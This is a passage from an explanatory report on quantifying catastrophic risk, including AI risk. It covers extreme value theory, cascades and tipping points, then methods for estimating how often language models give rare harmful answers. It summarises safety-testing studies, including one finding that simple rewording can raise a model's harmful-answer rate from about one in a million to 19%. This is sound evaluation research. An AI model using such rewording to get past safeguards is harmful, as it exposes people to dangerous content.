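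Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) accept the selection problem but found it small in practice. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, they used the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has survived to put an upper bound on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. The rule of three would give about 1 in 67,000, by excluding risks that would have left less than a 1 in 20 chance of surviving that long. They excluded only risks that would have made that chance less than one in a million, and got a bound of 1 in 14,000. To correct for selection, they then modelled how long a species might take to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the correction changed the bound by less than a factor of two. It became severe only if that development needed a long and nearly fixed time, which they thought implausible.

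They add that their limit doesn't cover dangers that early humans never faced, such as AI. The dispute about observers matters little for AI so far. A catastrophe that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, and if AI could cause extinction, four years of survival would be weak evidence about the rate on Thomas's view too.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

When there are no past disasters to count, analysts sometimes calculate a probability from theory, and the result can be extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at an Oxford conference put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰.

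Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for a sound argument. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then:

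P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones. About 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals contain an error, even though such errors can kill. Estimates of catastrophic risk also have a poor reputation. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 claims about the probability of existential hazards in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020). They found that two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than 10 million,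 although both used the same simple model. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), a talk on safety claims for critical systems, Strigini said that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong".

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a possible flaw mostly raises an estimate of 1 in a billion. The flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but the estimate has almost no room to fall. The same correction changes almost nothing when the first estimate is higher, such as a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

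Calculation is still useful despite the possibility of error. If a second, independent argument had the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and the risk would fall to about 2 in a billion. But independence is as hard to achieve here as it was for the reactor pumps. If 5% of the flaws were common to both arguments, perhaps because both relied on the same theory, the risk would be about 1 in 20 million.

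The correction is weakest in its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for illustration and acknowledge that this term is usually the harder one to estimate. If they had chosen 1 in a million, the corrected risk would be 2 in a billion. Their formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate but doesn't supply a reliable replacement. A developer who claimed a 1-in-a-billion risk from a new AI model would have to show that its argument was almost certainly free of error, which no field of engineering has managed for complex software.

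### Extrapolating from smaller events

Sometimes the record contains many small disasters but none as large as those of concern. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for such cases. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build sea dykes, which must withstand floods larger than any on record.

Extreme value theory rests on two theorems. The first, the block-maximum theorem, concerns the largest value in each block of data, such as the highest sea level in each year. If these yearly maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable pattern, that pattern belongs to a single family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary daily levels. The theorem resembles the better-known result that averages of many independent measurements tend towards a normal curve.

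The threshold theorem uses more of the data. Choose a high threshold *u* and record by how much each observation exceeds it. For the same wide class of distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. The chance that an event exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is then:

P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

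The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The tail index ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as events get larger. When ξ is 0, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential curve. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very large events are far more common than under an exponential curve. When ξ is negative, events have a maximum possible size.

Suppose that 1% of AI incidents cost more than a threshold of $100 million, and that the scale parameter σ is $50 million. An incident costing $1.1 billion exceeds the threshold by $1 billion, or 20 times σ.

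| Tail index ξ | Calculation | Chance that an incident costs more than $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 × e⁻²⁰ | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.01 × 11⁻² | about 8 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 × 21⁻¹ | about 5 in 10,000 |

The highest estimate is about 23 million times the lowest, even though the three curves have the same scale and the same rate of incidents above the threshold. The expected loss is finite only if the tail index ξ is below 1. If ξ is 1 or more, the average of the observed losses never settles down, because sooner or later a single loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

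An analyst has to estimate ξ from the few events above the threshold. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a lower threshold leaves more events, but the theorem may not be accurate there. When there is too little data for either a high or a low threshold, some researchers rely on judgement. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) takes the record of a conventional machine, such as a warehouse robot, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution. Experts choose that chance and the tail index until real data are available. This makes the assumption explicit, but the table shows how much the result would depend on the experts' choices.

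### Wars and epidemics

The best-known attempts to measure the tail of real catastrophes come from the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Their *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. From the 25 or so that killed more than 200,000, they estimated a tail index of 1.62, which would make the expected number of deaths infinite.

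That can't be true, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale and converted the result back. For epidemics above the threshold, they obtained an average of 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million in the historical data. The difference accounts for disasters that could have happened but are too rare to appear in a record of this length. They had used the same approach in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), where 565 wars over two thousand years also seemed at first to have an infinite average.

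Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that the growth rates of epidemics don't have a heavy tail even though the death tolls do. A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an outbreak kills e^(rt) people by time *t*, and the chance that its growth rate *r* exceeds some value *s* is e^(−bs), which falls off quickly. Then:

P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−b/t)

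This is a power law, the standard heavy-tailed curve, with a tail index of t/b. The tail gets heavier the longer an outbreak grows unchecked. The same math would apply to self-replicating malware until it ran out of machines to infect.

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, the physicist Álvaro Corral (2020) re-examined the 72 epidemics and was not convinced that they follow a power law. A log-normal curve, under which the logarithm of the death toll follows a normal curve, fitted them just as well, and its average is finite. Corral then generated 72 artificial epidemics from the log-normal curve, and their results on Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostic tests looked almost the same as those for the real data. The estimated tail index also kept falling as he raised the threshold, as expected if the data are log-normal.

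His two fitted curves nearly coincide over the range of the data but separate beyond it. When extended, the log-normal implies that about 1 in 400 epidemics would kill at least a billion people, and the power law about 1 in 60. Seventy-two events are too few to show which is right. Cirillo and Taleb's own standard error of 0.52 allows a tail index from about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values with a finite average. Their practical warning holds up better against the criticism than their estimate does, because under either curve most of the expected deaths come from a few enormous epidemics. A century without one is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

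The physicist Didier Sornette, whose study of reactor accidents appeared in the previous section, argues that some events, which he calls dragon-kings, are larger than even a power law would predict. Paris, for instance, is much bigger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Sornette believes that such outliers arise from mechanisms absent in smaller events, often self-amplifying feedback, and that they may therefore give some warning. If he is right, a curve fitted to ordinary events will underestimate the worst ones.

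Power laws produce apparent outliers by chance. Among 100 events drawn from a power law with a tail index of 1, the largest has a 10% chance of being more than ten times the size that one event in 100 should exceed on average. One or two extremely large events in a short record are therefore weak evidence for a separate mechanism unless someone can identify that mechanism independently. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes one for AI, a sudden jump when a system crosses a threshold, which the next section discusses.

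### A changing process and events of different kinds

All these methods need a process that stays roughly the same or changes in a way the analyst can describe. AI capabilities, the number of users and safeguards all change from year to year. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes was *h* in the first year and has doubled each year since. The four-year total is h + 2h + 4h + 8h = 15h, and a clean record limits that total to 3. So *h* is at most 0.2, and the limit for the fifth year is 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 catastrophes, more than four times the 0.75 that a constant rate gives. If safeguards had been improving faster than capabilities, the limit would be lower than 0.75. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, a clean record limits only the average rate over the period it covers.

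Extreme value theory also needs comparable events. The storms that threaten Dutch dykes differ in strength, but wind and tide drive all of them. A list of AI incidents might include bad medical advice, a wave of fraud and a stolen AI model. Analysts can still fit a tail to such a mixture, but a thousand cases of bad medical advice would tell them little about how many people an AI-assisted pandemic would kill.

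Past epidemics are a better guide to how severe an AI-enabled biological attack would be, because once a pathogen is spreading, it matters less how its makers got help. They are still an imperfect guide, since an attacker might design a pathogen to be worse than any natural disease. Analysts would also need another source to estimate how often AI would enable such an attack.

The statistical conditions are easier to meet for a narrower question about a single AI model. A tester can hold the model fixed and sample its answers millions of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to such data.

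## Can thresholds, feedback and cascades be modelled?

Extreme value theory fits a curve to the sizes of past events without modelling what made some of them so large. Other tools model the mechanism, such as one failure setting off others, several systems failing together, or feedback moving a system into a different state once it crosses a threshold. A tool predicts a jump only if an analyst can use it to locate the jump from measurements taken beforehand. Otherwise it just describes a jump that the analyst has already assumed.

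### Cascades

Suppose a faulty AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, sends bad instructions to other agents, and some of them go wrong and do the same. If each failure triggers *m* others on average, the first failure leads to *m* failures in the next round, *m*² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is below 1

Mathematicians call this a branching process.

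| Failures triggered by each failure (m) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If each failure triggers *m* others on average, raising *m* by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the expected cascade ten times as large. When *m* is above 1, some cascades continue until they run out of agents to infect. If failures trigger one another independently, this happens in about 2% of cascades when *m* is 1.01 and 58% when it is 1.5.

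When *m* is close to 1, a small error in it therefore causes a large error in the predicted cascade size. Suppose an engineer traces 1,000 failures and finds that they triggered 950 others. The estimate of *m* is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.89 to 1.01. Across that interval, the average cascade size ranges from nine failures to infinity. Values of *m* near 1 also produce heavy tails. When *m* is exactly 1, about 1 cascade in 125 exceeds 10,000 failures.

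Even so, a branching process can predict a jump. An operator can measure *m* while cascades are still small, and a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 over a year would be a reason to act before *m* reaches 1. The prediction fails if *m* changes suddenly, for example because a company connects two networks of agents or replaces the AI model that all the agents run on. It also misses failures that don't spread, such as a shared flaw that disables every agent at once.

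### Failures that happen together

Insurers and banks often model shared losses with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one. For two firms, it works like this:

P(loss A ≤ a and loss B ≤ b) = C(P(loss A ≤ a), P(loss B ≤ b))

The analyst estimates each firm's losses separately, then chooses the copula *C* that links them. This choice matters most for the largest losses. A Gaussian copula links the firms' losses the way correlated normal variables are linked, while a Gumbel copula makes their largest losses more likely to occur together. The table compares the two at the same overall rank correlation (Kendall's τ = 1/3).

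| If firm A has a loss this rare | Chance that B does too, if independent | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 100 | 1% | 13% | 42% |
| 1 year in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 41% |

Analysts could rarely tell from loss records which copula is right. In a century, the expected number of years in which both firms suffer a 1-in-100 loss is 0.13 under the Gaussian copula and 0.42 under the Gumbel, so under either copula the records would most likely contain no such year. If two firms rely on the same AI model, an analyst has a good reason to choose the Gumbel, which links extreme losses more strongly, but no data on how strong to make that link.

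A Markov chain suits systems that move between a few distinct states, such as working, minor fault and major failure. The chance of each move depends only on the current state. Suppose a machine develops a minor fault on 1 day in 100, and 1 minor fault in 100 becomes a major failure. It then has a major failure about once in 10,000 days. An AI replacement might halve the number of minor faults but also go straight from working to major failure on 1 day in 5,000. It would have fewer faults overall but a major failure about once in 4,000 days.

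Both tools need a distribution or probability for every part, and records for AI are short. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Elija Perrier proposes borrowing distributions from comparable processes. The previous section described one version, which adds a small chance of an extreme failure to a conventional machine's record. In another, the analyst first assumes that an AI component behaves exactly like the component it replaces, then refits the distribution as data arrive. Refitting soon corrects the estimate for ordinary days, but it can take decades to correct the estimate for extreme failures. If such a failure happens on 1 day in 10,000, the average wait for the first one is about 27 years.

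Perrier applies the approach to an imaginary company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In a copula simulation, using AI at all three stages cut the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but the average cost in the worst 5% of runs rose from 50 to 63. The results were worse in a Markov-chain simulation, where the chance of a cost above 100 units rose from 4% to 11%.

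These results follow from numbers that Perrier chose, including a 2% chance that the AI forecaster makes an extreme error. The errors meant to be extreme average 3.7%, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10%, so the extreme errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. Copulas and Markov chains can show how a sudden failure in one part of a system would affect the whole, but the analyst has to build that failure into the model.

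### Warning signs before a tipping point

At a tipping point, a gradual change in conditions causes an abrupt shift that may be hard to reverse. Picture a ball in a bowl. If something slowly flattens the bowl, the ball takes longer to settle after each nudge and wanders further, until eventually it rolls out. Climate scientists and ecologists look for this critical slowing down in ocean currents, lakes and forests. Near a stable state, a simple approximation is:

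yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + eₙ

Here *y* is the system's distance from its normal state, *e* is a random shock, and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The variance of *y* equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ². It is 1.3 times the variance of the shocks when φ is 0.5, 5.3 times when φ is 0.9, and 50 times when φ is 0.99. An analyst can therefore watch for rising variance and rising autocorrelation, which is the similarity between one reading and the next.

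According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), the method assumes that conditions change slowly and in a consistent direction, that shocks are small and simple, that data are plentiful, and that the system is close enough to the tipping point for the approximation to hold. A large shock can push even a stable system into a different state, and so can conditions that change faster than the system can adjust. In either case, recovery need not slow beforehand. Some systems even recover faster as a transition approaches, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026).

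Even a correct warning of a tipping point leaves its date uncertain. Suppose a system's recovery rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in ten years while conditions change steadily. Before a fold, the standard kind of abrupt tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, which puts the tipping point about 13 years away. Before a Hopf bifurcation, where the system starts to oscillate, the rate itself falls in a straight line, and the same data put the tipping point 30 years away.

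For AI, an analyst would first have to choose what to measure, such as how quickly error rates in a network of AI agents return to normal after a disturbance. But developers replace AI models abruptly, which breaks the assumption that conditions change slowly. A company might also make its network recover faster from small faults while leaving it vulnerable to a large one.

### How often the warnings work

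*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that looked for early warnings in real data. About 68% reported success, 25% mixed results and 3% failure. The reviewers were wary of these figures because journals favour positive results and most researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred. They also point out that the same signals can precede smooth, reversible changes.

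*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that choosing cases with hindsight can make warning signals appear to work when they do not. The study simulated animal populations that recover from small losses but die out below a critical size. Conditions were held constant, so no tipping point was approaching, yet 266 populations collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation still tended to rise in the data from just before those collapses. A population that happens to drift towards the critical size produces a run of low readings, which looks like slow recovery.

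Anyone who tested the signals only on past collapses would count these cases as successes. That would confuse the share of collapses that follow a signal with the share of signals that precede a collapse. Repeated laboratory experiments avoid this mistake because their samples include populations that survived.

When collapses are rare, a detector can catch most systems approaching a tipping point even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1 system in 100 is approaching a tipping point, and a detector raises an alarm for 80% of those systems and 10% of the others. Only about 7% of its alarms are correct. If only 1 system in 10,000 is approaching a tipping point, fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 is correct.

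### Can deep learning do better?

Real collapses are too few to train a deep-learning program, a neural network with many layers. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) instead simulated randomly generated equations and trained a network to tell runs heading for a tipping point from runs that were not. On systems outside its training set, the network clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. However, the test on real data favoured the network, because Bury and colleagues had picked cases in which earlier researchers had already seen slowing down.

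Later researchers tried to predict where the tipping point lies. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network on a system's behaviour and a record of what was driving the change. They discarded simulations without a tipping point, so the network's predictions depend on there being one ahead. An analyst who doesn't know what, if anything, is driving an AI system towards disaster couldn't use it.

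*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector, TipPFN, with several others. Each detector's score is roughly the chance that the detector ranks a system approaching a tipping point above one that is not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.57 |
| Network of Bury and colleagues | 0.61 |
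| Network of Zhuge and colleagues | 0.44 |
| TipPFN, given only the current data | 0.68 |
| TipPFN, also given two earlier episodes from the same system | 0.86 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older networks. They need at least 500 readings, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad shorter records, and the network of Zhuge and colleagues was built to locate a tipping point rather than to predict whether one is coming. TipPFN's own results are more informative. On a simulated Atlantic current that tips because conditions change too fast, it scored 0.26 without earlier episodes and 0.91 with two. On a noisy laboratory experiment with sound waves in a combustion chamber, it did little better than guessing, with or without earlier episodes.

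There have been no AI catastrophes from which an early-warning method could learn. Simulated ones might do instead. In a test on the extinction of water-flea populations, simulated extinctions worked even better than real ones, but ecologists already had a good simulation of water fleas. In October 2026, Du Plessis and colleagues still considered deep-learning detectors prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. Early-warning methods can predict a jump in a well-understood system that changes slowly, but no one has shown that AI and the society around it form such a system.

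### Simulating feedback

An analyst who can't observe the approach to a jump can instead simulate the process that would cause it. A system-dynamics model tracks a few totals and the flows between them. For instance, it could represent a loop in which AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI, until a shortage of chips slows the loop. An agent-based model simulates many individual actors, such as traders, hackers or companies, and gives each one rules for reacting to the others. Some researchers now use language models as the actors, as a later section explains.

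Some parameters can be measured directly, such as how many chips a factory makes. Theory can narrow the range of plausible values for others. Modellers adjust the rest until the simulation reproduces past data, and many different settings can do that. Suppose AI-enabled frauds number 100 in the first year and about double each year. A simulation in which the doubling continues indefinitely and one with a ceiling of 100,000 frauds a year can both reproduce the early figures.

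| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 4 | 800 | 794 |
| Year 11 | 102,400 | about 50,600 |
| Year 21 | 105 million | about 99,900 |

Four years of data can't distinguish the two, because they differ by less than 1% over that period. By year 21, one forecast is about a thousand times the other.

The same problem can make it unclear which policy would work. In the cascade of failing agents, *m* is the number of agents each one contacts multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the fault. Ten contacts with a 9% chance each give 0.9, and so do ninety contacts with a 1% chance each. Records of past cascades fit both cases equally well. But limiting each agent to twenty contacts would cut *m* to 0.2 in the second case and do nothing in the first. Telling the two cases apart would require counting the contacts directly.

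Climate scientists face this difficulty even with the laws of physics. Du Plessis and colleagues describe how a simple simulation of the Atlantic was calibrated, allowing for errors in both the data and the simulation. The calibration produced a region of parameter values that lead to collapse, rather than one critical value. A simulation of AI's effects on society has no equivalent laws for how companies, governments and attackers react. It can show that a set of assumptions leads to a runaway loop, or that a safeguard works across many parameter values. It can predict when a jump will happen only if measurements from outside the simulation narrow those values down.

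### AI catastrophe as a threshold crossing

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier applies the idea of a tipping point to AI directly. A control parameter α fluctuates at random. Below a critical value α_c, the AI system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and the loss is large. The main theorem concerns very large losses *y*:

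P(loss > y) = P(α > α_c + η(y))

The offset η(y) shrinks to zero as *y* grows. If the theorem applied, the chance of a catastrophe would equal the chance of crossing the threshold, and a regulator could control the risk by keeping α well below the threshold.

The theorem depends on the extreme assumption that every crossing causes unlimited damage. If the chance of crossing is 1%, the right-hand side approaches 1% as *y* grows, so a loss above $1 trillion and a loss above a million times that amount would have almost the same probability.

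In Perrier's worked example, the new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to the new state, the loss starts at zero, and a loss ten times as large requires α to go a hundred times as far past the threshold. The offset then grows with *y* instead of shrinking, which violates the theorem's condition. The threshold doesn't create a heavy tail in this example either. If the distance past the threshold has an exponential distribution, the losses have an even thinner tail, so a heavy tail has to come from the distribution assumed for α.

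Perrier's mathematics comes from catastrophe theory, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say fell into disuse after severe criticism of its methods. He offers no simulations or data, and leaves open what α measures. He suggests computing power, the system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on its safeguards, but nobody knows a critical value for any of these, so his framework can describe a jump but can't predict one. Prediction would require a quantity that researchers can measure in advance and whose critical value they know. The *m* of a branching process is such a quantity, with a critical value of 1, but it covers only failures that spread from one system to the next.

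## Can the rate of rare harmful outputs from an AI model be measured?

A single AI model is much easier to measure than the society around it, because a tester can send it as many prompts as the budget allows and count the harmful answers. The result depends on two kinds of chance. Users send different prompts, and most AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and a harmful answer later. For prompts *x*, the overall rate is:

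P(harm) = Σ P(x) × P(harmful answer | x)

A tester measures the rate of harmful outputs over a stated population of prompts, called the input distribution and written P(x). Some researchers vary the prompts, while others fix one prompt and vary the answers, so their numbers measure different things.

### Why plain sampling fails

Plain sampling estimates the rate by sending *n* prompts and counting the harmful answers. If the true rate is *p*, the estimate's typical error is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of *p*.

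If an AI model gives a harmful answer to 1 in a million prompts, a test of a million prompts has a 37% chance of finding none. Estimating the rate with a typical error of 23% takes about 19 million prompts. At one cent per prompt, measuring one rate on one model would cost $190,000, and the developer would have to pay again for the next version. Two other methods need far fewer samples.

### Importance sampling

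In importance sampling, the tester draws samples from an altered distribution *q*, in which harmful outputs are common, and gives each sample a weight that corrects for the alteration:

P(harm) = average over samples from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of sample *x* under the original distribution, and h(x) is 1 if the sample is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Imagine an AI model that answers a certain question harmfully once in 10,000 times, and an altered version that does so half the time. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. Out of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is:

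250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

The weights can't correct for outputs that never appear in the sample. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and nothing in the data will show that it is too low.

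### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The tester needs a score *S* for how bad an output is and a rising series of thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L₆:

P(S ≥ L₆) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L₆ | S ≥ L₅)

To estimate the rate of a rare harmful output, a tester runs 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the worst outputs. The least bad of those 100 outputs sets a threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts to get a new set of 1,000 whose outputs are all at least that bad. The worst 100 of these set the next threshold, and so on. Each threshold contributes a factor of 1 in 10, so the product of six factors is 1 in a million.

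With 1,000 independent cases in each of six stages, every stage adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The total is 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. So about 6,000 evaluations give the same precision as 19 million plain samples. This figure is idealised because altered prompts resemble the ones they came from and carry less information than independent ones.

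Splitting also works only if outputs get worse gradually. If an AI model jumps from harmless answers to catastrophic ones, collecting the worst tenth of its harmless answers doesn't help the tester find a catastrophic answer.

### First tests on tiny models

Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They called it low-probability estimation, which means estimating the chance that an AI model, given inputs from a stated distribution, produces a specified output that is too rare to find by sampling.

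Wu and Hilton tested the estimation methods in a very simple setting, using three language models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens). The prompts were strings of random tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight input distributions to find the true probabilities. For each distribution they then chose 256 tokens whose probability of being ranked first was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

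Two of the methods used importance sampling, sampling more of the prompts that made the target token likelier. Two others did not search for such prompts. The better of these recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an output, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing each first part with each second part from 65,536 runs gave 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate was the share of them that would produce the token. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

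Importance sampling was the most accurate method on average, though recombination also beat the best constant guess. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like recombination because importance sampling has to find a bad input before it can produce an estimate. They gave the example of a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash values as random.

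The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a more ambitious method. An analyst would describe the range of likely activations in a model's first layer, calculate the resulting range in each later layer, and use the last layer's range to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output, without having to observe such an output. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, the estimate would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

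That example assumes independence, as the pump calculation did. If one prompt in a million activated all 20 features, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁶. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

### Extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000

A team mostly from the AI company Anthropic then turned to realistic harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that a query which fails to get a harmful answer in a test may still have a small chance of getting one. The highest such chance in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows. Using the theory of extremes described earlier, they derived a formula for the level Q(n) that one query in *n* exceeds:

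−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Researchers estimated the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extrapolated. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in *n* cuts the logarithm by a third.

| One query in … | has at least this chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
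| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on versions of Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance of a harmful output among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases, but across all test sizes the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. The simpler method's underestimates also tended to be larger.

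In most of these tests, the harmful answer was one fixed sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate its probability without generating any answers. Real answers can give the same information in many wordings. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for keywords also gave accurate forecasts. The longest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but a popular AI model may receive billions of queries. The test queries and the forecast queries came from the same generator, so the experiments didn't test whether the forecasts hold when users start asking different things.

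Jones and colleagues also pointed out that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### Sampling whole answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues held the prompt fixed and measured how often the whole answer was harmful. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models whose weights anyone can download, and used another AI model to judge the answers.

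| AI model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have rated the second and third models equally safe and missed most of the requests that could lead to harm.

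Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model. They matched the rates found by plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so an outside tester couldn't use it on ChatGPT or Claude without the developer's help.

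Their least reassuring result was that rewording a request often moved the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. They had an AI model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. In one case, the worst rephrasing raised the estimated rate from about 1 in a million to 19%. The 1 in a million figure is uncertain, because 10,000 plain samples can't confirm a rate that low. High estimates are easier to check, and plain sampling did produce harmful answers sooner for the rephrasings that had them.

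### Which errors matter more

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to Wu and Hilton's tiny models and asked how to score an estimate. Wu and Hilton had used this penalty, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody testing a real system would know those probabilities.

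Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also built a splitting method that works on activations instead of text. When they penalised both errors about equally, splitting beat every earlier method on two of the three models and roughly tied with recombination on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate.

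A regulator worried about mass death might reasonably prefer the second penalty, but a method that usually overestimates the rate can still underestimate it in a particular case. The splitting method draws activations from a curve fitted to the real ones, and some of its estimates were far too low where the curve's tail was wrong.

Parulekar and Liu also describe some progress on the Alignment Research Center's idea. A 2026 method that works without sampling can outperform sampling on some rare events, but only in networks with random, untrained weights. An AI model's dangerous abilities come from training, so success on an untrained network is only a first step.

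### Testing commercial models from outside

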